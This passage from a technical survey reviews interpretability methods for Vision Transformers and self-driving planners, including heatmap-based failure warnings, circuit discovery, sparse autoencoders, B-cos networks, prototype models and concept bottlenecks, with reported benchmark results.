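Computing one heatmap took between 3 and 21 minutes, depending on the planner. Developers could use the method to choose recorded scenes for review, but it is too slow to use in a moving car. The recordings also can't show how a planner would respond to the results of its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe their method as "diagnostic rather than certificatory" and recommend separate safety tests.

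### A warning doesn't have to be faithful

A heatmap can warn of failures without correctly explaining what drove a particular decision, as long as it changes reliably before they happen. For example, the RISE heatmaps were clearly less faithful than the main method's in deletion tests (0.424 against 0.210 on BridgeAD, where lower is better), yet they still predicted collisions better than chance. Their signal was weaker than the main method's, so faithfulness may still help.

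A map can also be faithful without helping to detect bad decisions. If a planner relies on the vehicle ahead in both its good and its bad decisions, a perfectly faithful map would look the same in both cases.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) had already used heatmaps as live warnings, monitoring a convolutional network that kept a simulated car in its lane. It computes its "attention maps" with SmoothGrad, from gradients rather than attention weights. It then turns each map into a score, such as its average brightness, and raises an alarm when the score is unusual for normal driving. It predicted up to 98% of failures, up to three seconds ahead.

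A method that produces no heatmap did better than ThirdEye. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and raised an alarm when the copies disagreed. With five copies, this caught 94% of failures, and 78% of the alarms were correct. ThirdEye caught 88%, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was also about 100 times slower, because it has to compute a heatmap for every frame. These results come from one type of convolutional network in one simulator, but they give little reason to choose heatmaps if a manufacturer only wants a warning. An investigator would learn from the disagreement that the situation was difficult, but not why.

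### Redundancy instead of explanation

Car makers have long used redundant parts to protect against failures they can't rule out. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets engineers split a strict safety requirement into less strict ones for several subsystems, provided the subsystems are independent.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying this idea inside a transformer. Separate encoders would process camera images, depth maps and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses), and attention would combine their outputs in a shared representation. If fog obscured the camera's view, the lidar encoder could still supply enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance. Safety would rest on having several different sources of information and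 would not require anyone to explain a decision.

The proposal is a concept that has not been tested in experiments, and its design weakens the independence it needs between camera and lidar. Kirchner and colleagues outline an implementation in which software converts the lidar data into an image and aligns it with the camera's picture, and a single Vision Transformer processes both. A fault in that transformer would affect both sources. They compare the combining step to a vote between redundant systems. But attention blends its inputs, so a faulty encoder could distort the result, whereas a vote compares separate answers and can reject one. They leave how to verify independence to future work.

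Redundant sensors also can't correct a planner that misuses accurate information. PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object and still ignored the construction site once the cones were gone. Extra copies of the planner might not help either, because copies trained on the same scenes could all learn to rely on the cones and then make the same mistake.

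## Tracing circuits and features inside Vision Transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) argues that heatmaps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned. Suppose a camera-based planner relied on traffic cones as heavily as PlanT 2.0 did. A faithful heatmap could highlight the cones, but it would look the same whether the model had recognised cones, responded to the colour orange or detected roadworks in general. It also wouldn't show how the model used that information.

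Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its internal computations. Some researchers look for circuits, small sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to produce a given behaviour. Others break the model's internal vectors into features that people can name.

### Finding a circuit by swapping signals

Every attention head and feed-forward block reads from the residual stream, the running total of what earlier components have added. An analyst can therefore draw the model as a wiring diagram, in which each connection is one component's contribution to the input of a later one. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, introduced Vi-CD, a method that prunes this diagram until it contains little more than what the model needs to recognise one class:

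1. Collect 128 pictures of the class, such as zebras, that the model classifies correctly. Make a copy of each picture without the zebra, using software that cuts out the animal and paints in a plausible background (inpainting).
2. Run the model on both versions and save what each component adds to the residual stream.
3. Choose one connection and replace the signal it carries with the signal from the zebra-free copy. This swap is called activation patching.
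4. If the score for "zebra" barely changes, make the swap permanent. Otherwise restore the original signal. Then test the next connection.

At any stage, the input to component v is

Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃)]

where rᵤ(x) is what component u adds for the original picture x, rᵤ(x̃) is what it adds for the copy, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the connection is still in the circuit and 0 if not. Suppose a block receives 3 from one head and 1 from another on the original, and 0.5 and 0.9 on the copy. Swapping the second head's signal changes the block's input only from 4 to 3.9, so that connection will probably go. Swapping the first head's signal changes the input to 1.5, so that connection will probably stay. (The real signals are vectors, not single numbers.)

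For a language model, a researcher can create the second input by changing a word, such as replacing one name with another. In an image, an object usually covers many patches, and blacking them out would introduce the same artefacts that distort deletion tests, so Vi-CD uses inpainting instead.

The number of connections is also a problem because Vi-CD has to test them one at a time. To reduce the number, Vi-CD treats the 12 heads in a layer as sharing one input, which leaves about 2,000 connections in ViT-B.

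Żukowska and colleagues tested a circuit's faithfulness by letting only its connections carry signals from the original picture and measuring how often the model still recognised the class. On ViT-B, circuits with about 200 connections, fewer than 10% of the total, kept nearly perfect accuracy. Equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the best earlier method, needed up to ten times as many connections. EAP-IG comes from work on language models and uses gradients to estimate how important each connection is.

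This is a direct test, but it uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would also pass. In a further experiment on CLIP, the researchers merged the circuits for two classes, and the merged circuit could tell the classes apart without extra training. This is some evidence that each circuit is specific to its class.

The choice of copy also limits what a circuit can reveal. The inpainted copies keep the original background, so connections that carry only background information have the same signal in both versions, and Vi-CD prunes them. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it focuses the circuit on the object, but it could be a serious drawback in an audit. If a developer removed the pneumonia from an X-ray but left the hospital's metal marker, the circuit would contain no route for the marker, however much the model relied on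 it. To find that route, the developer would have to suspect the marker already and remove it from the copies.

### Correcting CLIP when a picture contains misleading text

CLIP sometimes classifies a picture by the text in it. If someone writes "orange" across a photograph of a dog, the model may label the photograph "orange". Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to find circuits for 13 words that often fooled an openly available CLIP model. They used the picture with the word as the original and the picture without it as the copy, so the circuits trace the effect of the text.

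They then calculated the average change the word caused in the output of each component in the circuit. When the model processed a new picture, they subtracted that change wherever it appeared. The table shows the results for three ways of adding text.

| Text added | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy on clean pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
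| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the strength of the correction to prevent about 90% of successful attacks, so the first column partly reflects that choice. The other two columns, which are more informative, show that the correction restored much of the lost accuracy and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures, except when the text ran around the border. Applying the same correction to an equal number of random connections prevented far fewer attacks, which is good evidence that the circuits carry the effect of the text.

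A second experiment gave a less clear result. CLIP matched harmless pictures to captions with inserted weapon words 11.7% of the time. Correcting weapon circuits reduced this to about 5%, but correcting random connections also reduced it, to about 9%, so some of the benefit came from changing any connections, not from targeting the weapon circuits.

### Breaking a token into features

A circuit shows which components pass signals to one another, but not what the signals represent. Looking at individual entries of a token's vector doesn't help much, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things.

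A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. A common version computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b

where x is the token's vector and z holds the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and x̂ is the reconstructed vector. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The remainder, x − x̂, is the error term, the part of the vector that the features miss. Unlike models with built-in concepts, a sparse autoencoder is not told which features to find, so people have to work out what each one means.

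The residual replacement model study trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and CLIP, and interpreted about 6,600 features by hand from the patches and images that activated each one most strongly. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when they aligned with the patch grid. A later one responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animals. In every layer, sixteen volunteers with no background in the field found features easier to interpret than single entries of the activation vector.

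Naming features is harder for images than for text because many visual patterns have no short description. Some features in the middle layers, for example, responded to the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Automatic naming tools often choose from a fixed list of concepts, so they can miss such patterns.

### From green and round to Granny Smith

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* then connects the features of successive layers. The strength of the connection from feature u to feature d in the next layer is

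I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′)

where m is the score of the class relative to the average class and u′ is the median value of u. The formula estimates how much u's departure from its usual value affects the score through d. The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features that contributed most to those, and so on back to the first.

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contained features for green. Features for round shapes appeared about halfway through the network, and features for round fruit appeared two layers later. Near the end, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combined colour and shape. This sequence comes much closer to explaining the model's reasoning than a heatmap highlighting the apple would.

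The "freight car" circuit was more useful. The feature for freight cars drew on features for wheels, containers and graffiti, because many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti. A heatmap could have highlighted the painted side of the car, but it could hardly have separated the graffiti from the container.

For each of seven classes, the researchers used one picture to find a misleading feature of this kind, then switched it off. The model became better at telling pictures that contained the class from pictures with only the misleading cue. Its average AUC on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy hardly changed (84.9% before, 84.8% after). A method that searches the whole training set for such cues reached an average AUC of 0.917. However, the researchers already knew from earlier work that these seven classes had misleading cues.

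To keep the circuits small, the method averages each feature over all the patches. It can therefore show that the model detected graffiti but not where, while a heatmap shows the location but not what was detected there. The method also accounts for the attention and feed-forward steps between layers only through gradients.

### How much survives replacement

If features fully explained a model, it would work just as well with its internal vectors replaced by those features. The residual replacement model's circuits scored 94.1% for faithfulness on ViT-B/16, 85.1% on DINOv2 and 82.3% on CLIP, compared with about 30% for randomly chosen features. Faithfulness here measures how much of the class score a circuit recovers, not accuracy, and is averaged over circuits of many sizes, including very large ones. A circuit with three features per layer, like the one for the apple, could recover much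 less.

A check of the connections between features gave weaker results. Removing a ViT-B/16 circuit's features from one layer reduced the activation of its features in later layers by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. Much of what activates a later feature must therefore come from outside the circuit.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured accuracy directly. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a step in the computation instead of reconstructing a vector. It takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output from a few features. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from earlier layers also contribute to the prediction:

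ŷⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢⱼ, for all layers i up to j

where zᵢ holds the features of layer i, Wᵢⱼ translates them into a contribution to layer j, and ŷⱼ is the predicted output of block j. The sum shows how much each earlier layer contributed. These are results for a CLIP model with patches of 32 × 32 pixels:

| What the transcoders replaced | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
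| Nothing | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| All 12 blocks, class token only | 61.7% | 80.9% |
| Last five blocks, all tokens | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| All 12 blocks, all tokens | 51.1% | 68.9% |

Replacing the blocks for the class token alone did not reduce accuracy, but this is a weak test because the original model still processed every patch. When the transcoders replaced everything, small errors in early layers affected all the later ones, and accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on both sets of pictures. A model with 16 × 16 patches lost less accuracy, falling from 84.3% to 83.1% on ImageNet-100 with the most successful type of transcoder.

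A replacement model can be as accurate as the original but correct on different images. Explaining one diagnosis requires the two to agree on that scan. Such agreement is far from assured in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an 18-layer model whose top prediction matched that of its full replacement on only about half of the test prompts.

Researchers can force an exact match by copying the attention weights from the original run and adding the error back at every layer. The resulting explanation treats the attention weights as given, so it can't show why the model attended to a lesion and not to the area next to it. The explanation also includes the error, and nobody can name what the error represents. The residual replacement model has the same problem with errors. An error term was one of the important contributors in its circuit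 for a feature that detects the left side of objects.

### One class, one dataset, one training run

Vi-CD finds a circuit for a class, but a radiologist wants to know how the model reached its answer for one patient's scan. A model can process images of the same class in different ways, so a circuit for "pneumonia" might not explain this patient's result. Applying Vi-CD to the one scan would require a convincing copy of it without the disease. The circuits also became less consistent when the researchers used fewer images.

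Even with 128 pictures, the circuits varied. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each class with different pictures. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either. If both circuits have 200 connections, each lacks 22 to 50 of the other's. The least stable connections came from attention heads, the only components that move information between patches.

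The researchers attribute this to redundancy, because several overlapping circuits can do the same job. That is plausible, and it means the model may still be able to use a connection that is missing from one circuit. Someone checking for a shortcut would therefore have to run the search many times.

Features also vary between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Common, clear features tend to be stable, but rare ones tend to vary, which is a concern in medicine, where a rare finding can matter a great deal. Most of this evidence comes from language models. The survey recommends treating a set of features as one valid approximation rather than as the model's true components.

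Some methods can trace how a model processes a single image. The residual replacement model does so in seconds, but it estimates effects from gradients instead of testing each connection. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, used transcoders in the language decoder to trace Gemma-3-4B's answers about single images. Human experts then grouped the features into circuits. The experts used attention rollout maps from the image encoder to see what a feature on an image token might represent, so the weaknesses of those maps also affect their interpretations.

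### Medical and driving models

Researchers have begun to look for features in medical models. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, and used another model to name the features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that models trained without labels contain features that correspond to anatomy.

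In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid and colleagues (2025) found features in the radiology model MAIRA-2 for pacemakers, tubes and fluid around the lungs. A developer who suspected that a model was detecting collapsed lungs by their chest tubes would look for a feature for tubes, but finding one doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it. The researchers' attempts to influence what the model wrote by changing features had "mixed success". None of these three studies traces a circuit from a scan to a diagnosis.

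Work on driving has gone further in connecting features to decisions. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner that processes front-camera images with a Vision Transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the token that the planner uses to choose a path, not on the Vision Transformer itself. Groups of features predicted whether the car would turn or go straight with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less impressive because the planner receives the intended direction as an input.

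Gagvani and colleagues ran a better test using their edited images. They changed green lights to red and added stop signs or pedestrians, then recorded which features responded. Separately, they strengthened each feature and measured whether the planner braked harder. If the features explained the braking, strengthening those that responded to a red light should also make the planner brake harder. The two effects had the same direction in only 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was 0.17. They acknowledge that some features that respond to the edits have no clear effect on braking. They tested the planner only on recorded drives, where its decisions could not affect what happened next.

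*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis to two driving planners, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS scores each possible path separately on criteria such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. A feature for a car directly ahead affected the traffic-light score as well as the collision scores. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the model learned this link because cars often queue at lights. If so, the planner might handle a red light less well on an empty road. A developer could test this by removing the car ahead from recorded scenes while leaving the light red.

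## Vision Transformers designed to explain their own decisions

Researchers can build a model that people can follow from the start, as Rudin recommends, instead of tracing circuits in a trained one. For Vision Transformers, they have tried restricting the layers (B-cos transformers), comparing the image with stored examples (prototype models) and predicting named findings before the answer (concept bottlenecks). The explanation consists of numbers the model uses to make its decision, but it can still mislead if those numbers are determined by something in the image other than what they are supposed to represent.

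### A linear map for each image

A linear model is easy to explain because its score is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) redesigned each part of the transformer so that, for any one image, the whole network acts like a linear model:

y(x) = W(x)x

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, and W(x) is a matrix that the network computes for that image. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight for "malignant" gives a heatmap whose values add up to the score for "malignant".

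Attention already fits this form, because its output is a weighted sum of value vectors. Most of the other layers use the B-cos transform:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

In this formula, x is the layer's input, ŵ is a weight vector scaled to length 1, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and B is a fixed number, often 2. With B = 2, an input of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9, an ordinary layer with the same weights outputs 9 and a B-cos layer outputs 8.1. If the cosine falls to 0.3, the ordinary layer outputs 3 and the B-cos layer only 0.9. Weights therefore produce a large output only when they resemble the input, so training pushes them towards patterns typical of each class, which makes the heatmap readable. Many ordinary networks also act like a linear model on each image, apart from constant terms, but their maps look like noise.

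Like CP-LRP, the heatmap treats the attention weights as constants. If a hospital's marker affects the score only by making the class token attend to the lungs, the heatmap assigns the whole score to the lungs.

Position embeddings cause a smaller gap in the explanation. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that part of the score comes from these embeddings, which don't correspond to any pixel. The earlier design avoided this by building position into the attention weights.

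### What B-cos costs

Böhle, Singh and colleagues trained ordinary and B-cos Vision Transformers on ImageNet with the same recipe. Some versions had four convolutional layers in front of the transformer.

| Size | Ordinary | B-cos | Ordinary, with convolutions | B-cos, with convolutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
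| Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 77.9% | 77.8% |

The loss in accuracy is large for small models and almost disappears for big ones. It might be larger in comparisons with better-trained models, since B-cos versions of ConvNeXt scored 4.4 to 5.0 points lower than originals trained with a carefully tuned recipe. *B-cos Networks* (2022), which introduced the idea for convolutional networks, also reported that training and running the models took up to 60% longer.

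To test the heatmaps, Böhle and colleagues put four pictures of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive values for each class fell on the right picture. The built-in map of the B-cos Base model scored 74.6%, compared with 55.2% for integrated gradients on the same model. With the convolutional layers, the built-in map scored 86.5%. These results are good evidence that the maps are class-specific. However, the transformer processed the grid in overlapping windows the size of one picture, so it never processed the whole grid at once.

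*B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features* (Tran, Lahiani and colleagues, 2024) reports that B-cos models were a few points less accurate on medical images. In models with 22 million parameters, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.1% on colon tissue and from 93.1% to 89.8% on white blood cells. Two experts who didn't know which model was which preferred the maps from the B-cos models. They judged attention maps and post-hoc relevance maps, not the built-in linear map. Because they judged whether the maps highlighted medically relevant features, their preference is evidence of plausibility.

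Results on chest X-rays come from convolutional networks. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found that a B-cos ConvNeXt was slightly less accurate at detecting pneumonia than the original (79.4% against 81.0%) but detected 79.9% of the cases instead of 44.8%. Its AUC was also higher (about 0.88 against 0.82), so a lower threshold for predicting pneumonia does not fully explain the gain.

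The B-cos heatmaps had a grid pattern over the X-ray, which faithfully reflected how the network shrinks its feature maps. Arya and colleagues removed the pattern by changing the network instead of smoothing the heatmaps. On a ResNet-50, this roughly doubled the heatmaps' overlap with radiologists' boxes, from 4.7% to about 10%, which is still low.

### Classifying by resemblance

A prototype model justifies its answer by pointing out that part of the image looks like part of a training image. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) built one called ProtoViT in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. For each of 200 bird species, it stores ten prototypes, each made of up to four vectors. It classifies a picture as follows:

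1. A Vision Transformer turns the picture into tokens, and the model subtracts the class token from each patch token.
2. For each prototype, the model looks for neighbouring patches whose tokens are most similar to the stored vectors, and adds up the similarities.
3. A final layer computes each species' score as a weighted sum of these totals.

During training, ProtoViT replaces each prototype with the closest tokens from a training image, so users can see the patches those tokens came from. ProtoPFormer, an earlier model, skips this step because it reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues object that nobody can know what a ProtoPFormer prototype represents, since even the closest training patch may be quite different from it.

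They report these accuracies for models built on the same transformers:

| Transformer | Birds: ordinary | Birds: ProtoPFormer | Birds: ProtoViT | Cars: ordinary | Cars: ProtoPFormer | Cars: ProtoViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 86.2% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| DeiT-Small | 84.3% | 84.9% | 85.4% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| CaiT-XXS | 84.0% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 92.4% |

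Prototypes apparently do not reduce accuracy here. The figures for the ordinary models and ProtoPFormer come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of ProtoViT's lead.

Birds and cars also suit the method, because bird species and car models differ in small, distinct parts. Disease is often harder to divide into such parts. Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović (2025) note in *PiPViT* that prototypes for medical images are often too small to show how far a lesion extends and don't always match signs of disease that people recognise. Their model for retinal scans learns prototypes that approximate the extent of a lesion.

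Good accuracy doesn't guarantee good prototypes either. *OPAL* (2026) removed two mechanisms that keep its prototypes distinct and tied to one place. Accuracy stayed the same, but the prototypes became much less consistent from picture to picture.

### When each part has to stand alone

ProtoViT's explanation points to patches, but the tokens it compares contain information from the whole image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much this matters in *Keeping Parts Honest*. They encoded each highlighted region with all other patches removed from the sequence, so that its tokens could contain only what was in the region. They also retrained the last layers of each model under this restriction. Their own model, IsoPartFormer, always encodes parts separately. These are accuracies on the 200 bird species:

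| Model | Whole image | Regions alone | Regions alone, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| IsoPartFormer, Base size | 92.2% | – | 90.7% |

Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so ProtoViT lost nearly all of its accuracy. This is partly because its regions are tiny, and with larger ones it reached 44.8%. Yet its explanation presents those tiny regions as the evidence for the answer. Retraining also answers the objection that the model failed only because it had never encountered isolated regions.

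A second test is harder to interpret. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a region, its ProtoViT similarity score remained at 82.5% of the original, which they attribute to information from elsewhere in the image. But removing the other regions instead changed the score by only 9.8%. Because most of the score remained in both cases, much of it may be a constant that almost any image would get.

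They also checked whether a part's reported contribution predicts the effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.11 for ProtoViT and 0.14 for ProtoPFormer.

Ma and colleagues had acknowledged the problem but argued that deep convolutional networks share it. In their test with small changes designed to mislead the model, ProtoViT's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8%, while that of ProtoPNet, the original convolutional prototype model, fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. This supports their claim that ProtoViT is no worse than convolutional prototype models, but it doesn't show that the highlighted patches contain the evidence.

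IsoPartFormer comes closer to showing this. It divides the object into six parts, encodes each part separately and lets parts exchange information only in pairs. The class score is the exact sum of the contributions from parts and pairs, and these contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing a part. The Base version scored 1.5 percentage points lower on birds and 3.2 lower on aircraft than the same model with unrestricted attention.

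This is the best evidence here that a built-in explanation can be both faithful and efficient, though none of the 11 test sets was medical. Information from outside a part still seems able to enter in one way. The model first uses learned image features to set each part's boundaries, so pixels outside a part may affect its outline.

### Whether people see the same resemblance

Even if a region contains the evidence, "this looks like that" helps only if the model's similarity scores match the user's judgment of what looks alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two may differ, because specially designed noise or JPEG compression artifacts could distort ProtoPNet's scores. A hospital that compresses its images differently could therefore get strange matches, and a radiologist might not be able to tell why.

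Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared models' similarity scores with people's ratings in *HIVE*, a set of 19 online studies with 950 participants. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. For ProtoPNet, they found no significant relationship.

Participants also tended to believe the model's answers, even wrong ones. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct answers and 53.6% of its wrong ones. With Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary network, they accepted 72.4% of correct answers and 67.2% of wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. When the model was right, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. So the built-in explanations did not consistently help people more than a post-hoc heatmap.

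*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's design was unfair to prototype models because people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and because the studies hid the similarity scores that the models use. The first objection weakens the correlations but doesn't apply to the task of choosing one of four answers, which requires no such rating. The second is fair if the aim is to test whether people can follow the computation, but showing the scores could let participants pick the answer with the highest total without judging any resemblance.

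The HIVE participants were not bird experts, and all the prototype models were convolutional. The mismatch could be worse in a Vision Transformer, where a patch's similarity score can depend on the rest of the picture, but this needs testing.

### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck predicts findings that people have named in advance and computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) describes one for lung nodules on CT scans. It predicts six features that radiologists rate, such as how spiky or lobed a nodule is, and combines them in a logistic formula for malignancy.

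A version with two findings shows how this works. Suppose the formula is

score = −3 + 4 × spikes + 2 × lobes

and the network gives a nodule 0.9 for spikes and 0.5 for lobes. The score is −3 + 3.6 + 1 = 1.6, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 83%. A radiologist who sees a smooth edge can change the 0.9 to 0.1. The score becomes −1.6 and the probability falls to 17%. Heatmaps do not allow this kind of correction.

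The formula is transparent, but the network that produces the 0.9 is not. Suppose a nodule gets 0.5 for both findings, so the probability of malignancy is 50%. If the network has learned to raise the "spikes" score to 0.8 whenever a hospital's marker is visible, the probability rises to 77%. The explanation would wrongly attribute this increase to the nodule's spikes instead of the marker.

Researchers call this leakage. According to Parveen and Zia's summary of earlier work, it inflates accuracy and makes corrections less reliable. In the example, a radiologist who corrected "spikes" would also remove the marker's influence without knowing it was there.

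Leakage is hard to measure because real findings are correlated. If spiky nodules are often lobed, even perfect predictions of one would contain information about the other. Parveen and Zia separated this expected overlap from the rest and found that their final model had about as much overlap as the true findings would produce.

Papers also disagree about how serious leakage is. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) challenges the models' name, while *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage. One reason to tolerate leakage is that a list of findings is rarely complete, so a model limited to the list may miss disease. But leakage would still mislead a radiologist who reads the findings as the model's reasons.

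Concept bottlenecks generally lose some accuracy, but that doesn't establish how much a Vision Transformer of a given size would lose. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that combining the named findings with other image features reduces both the loss of accuracy and leakage, compared with ordinary concept bottlenecks. However, the answer then no longer depends only on the named findings.

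### An exact guarantee with an uninformative map

Parveen and Zia also tried to guarantee where in the image the findings come from. Their network, which is a Mamba model rather than a Vision Transformer, has a gate that closes about two thirds of the patches. With the gate fixed, changing the closed patches left the malignancy score exactly the same in all 15 trained models. The AUC was 0.843 with and without the gate.

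The guarantee depends on keeping the gate fixed. In an earlier version, replacing the closed patches with air and recomputing the gate reopened all of them.

The map of open patches also failed a randomisation check. When Parveen and Zia trained the model on shuffled labels, its maps matched those from a properly trained model as closely as the maps from two properly trained models matched each other. The map mostly reflected the nodule outlines they had used to train the gate. Post-hoc methods ranked the patches by importance better than the built-in gate did.
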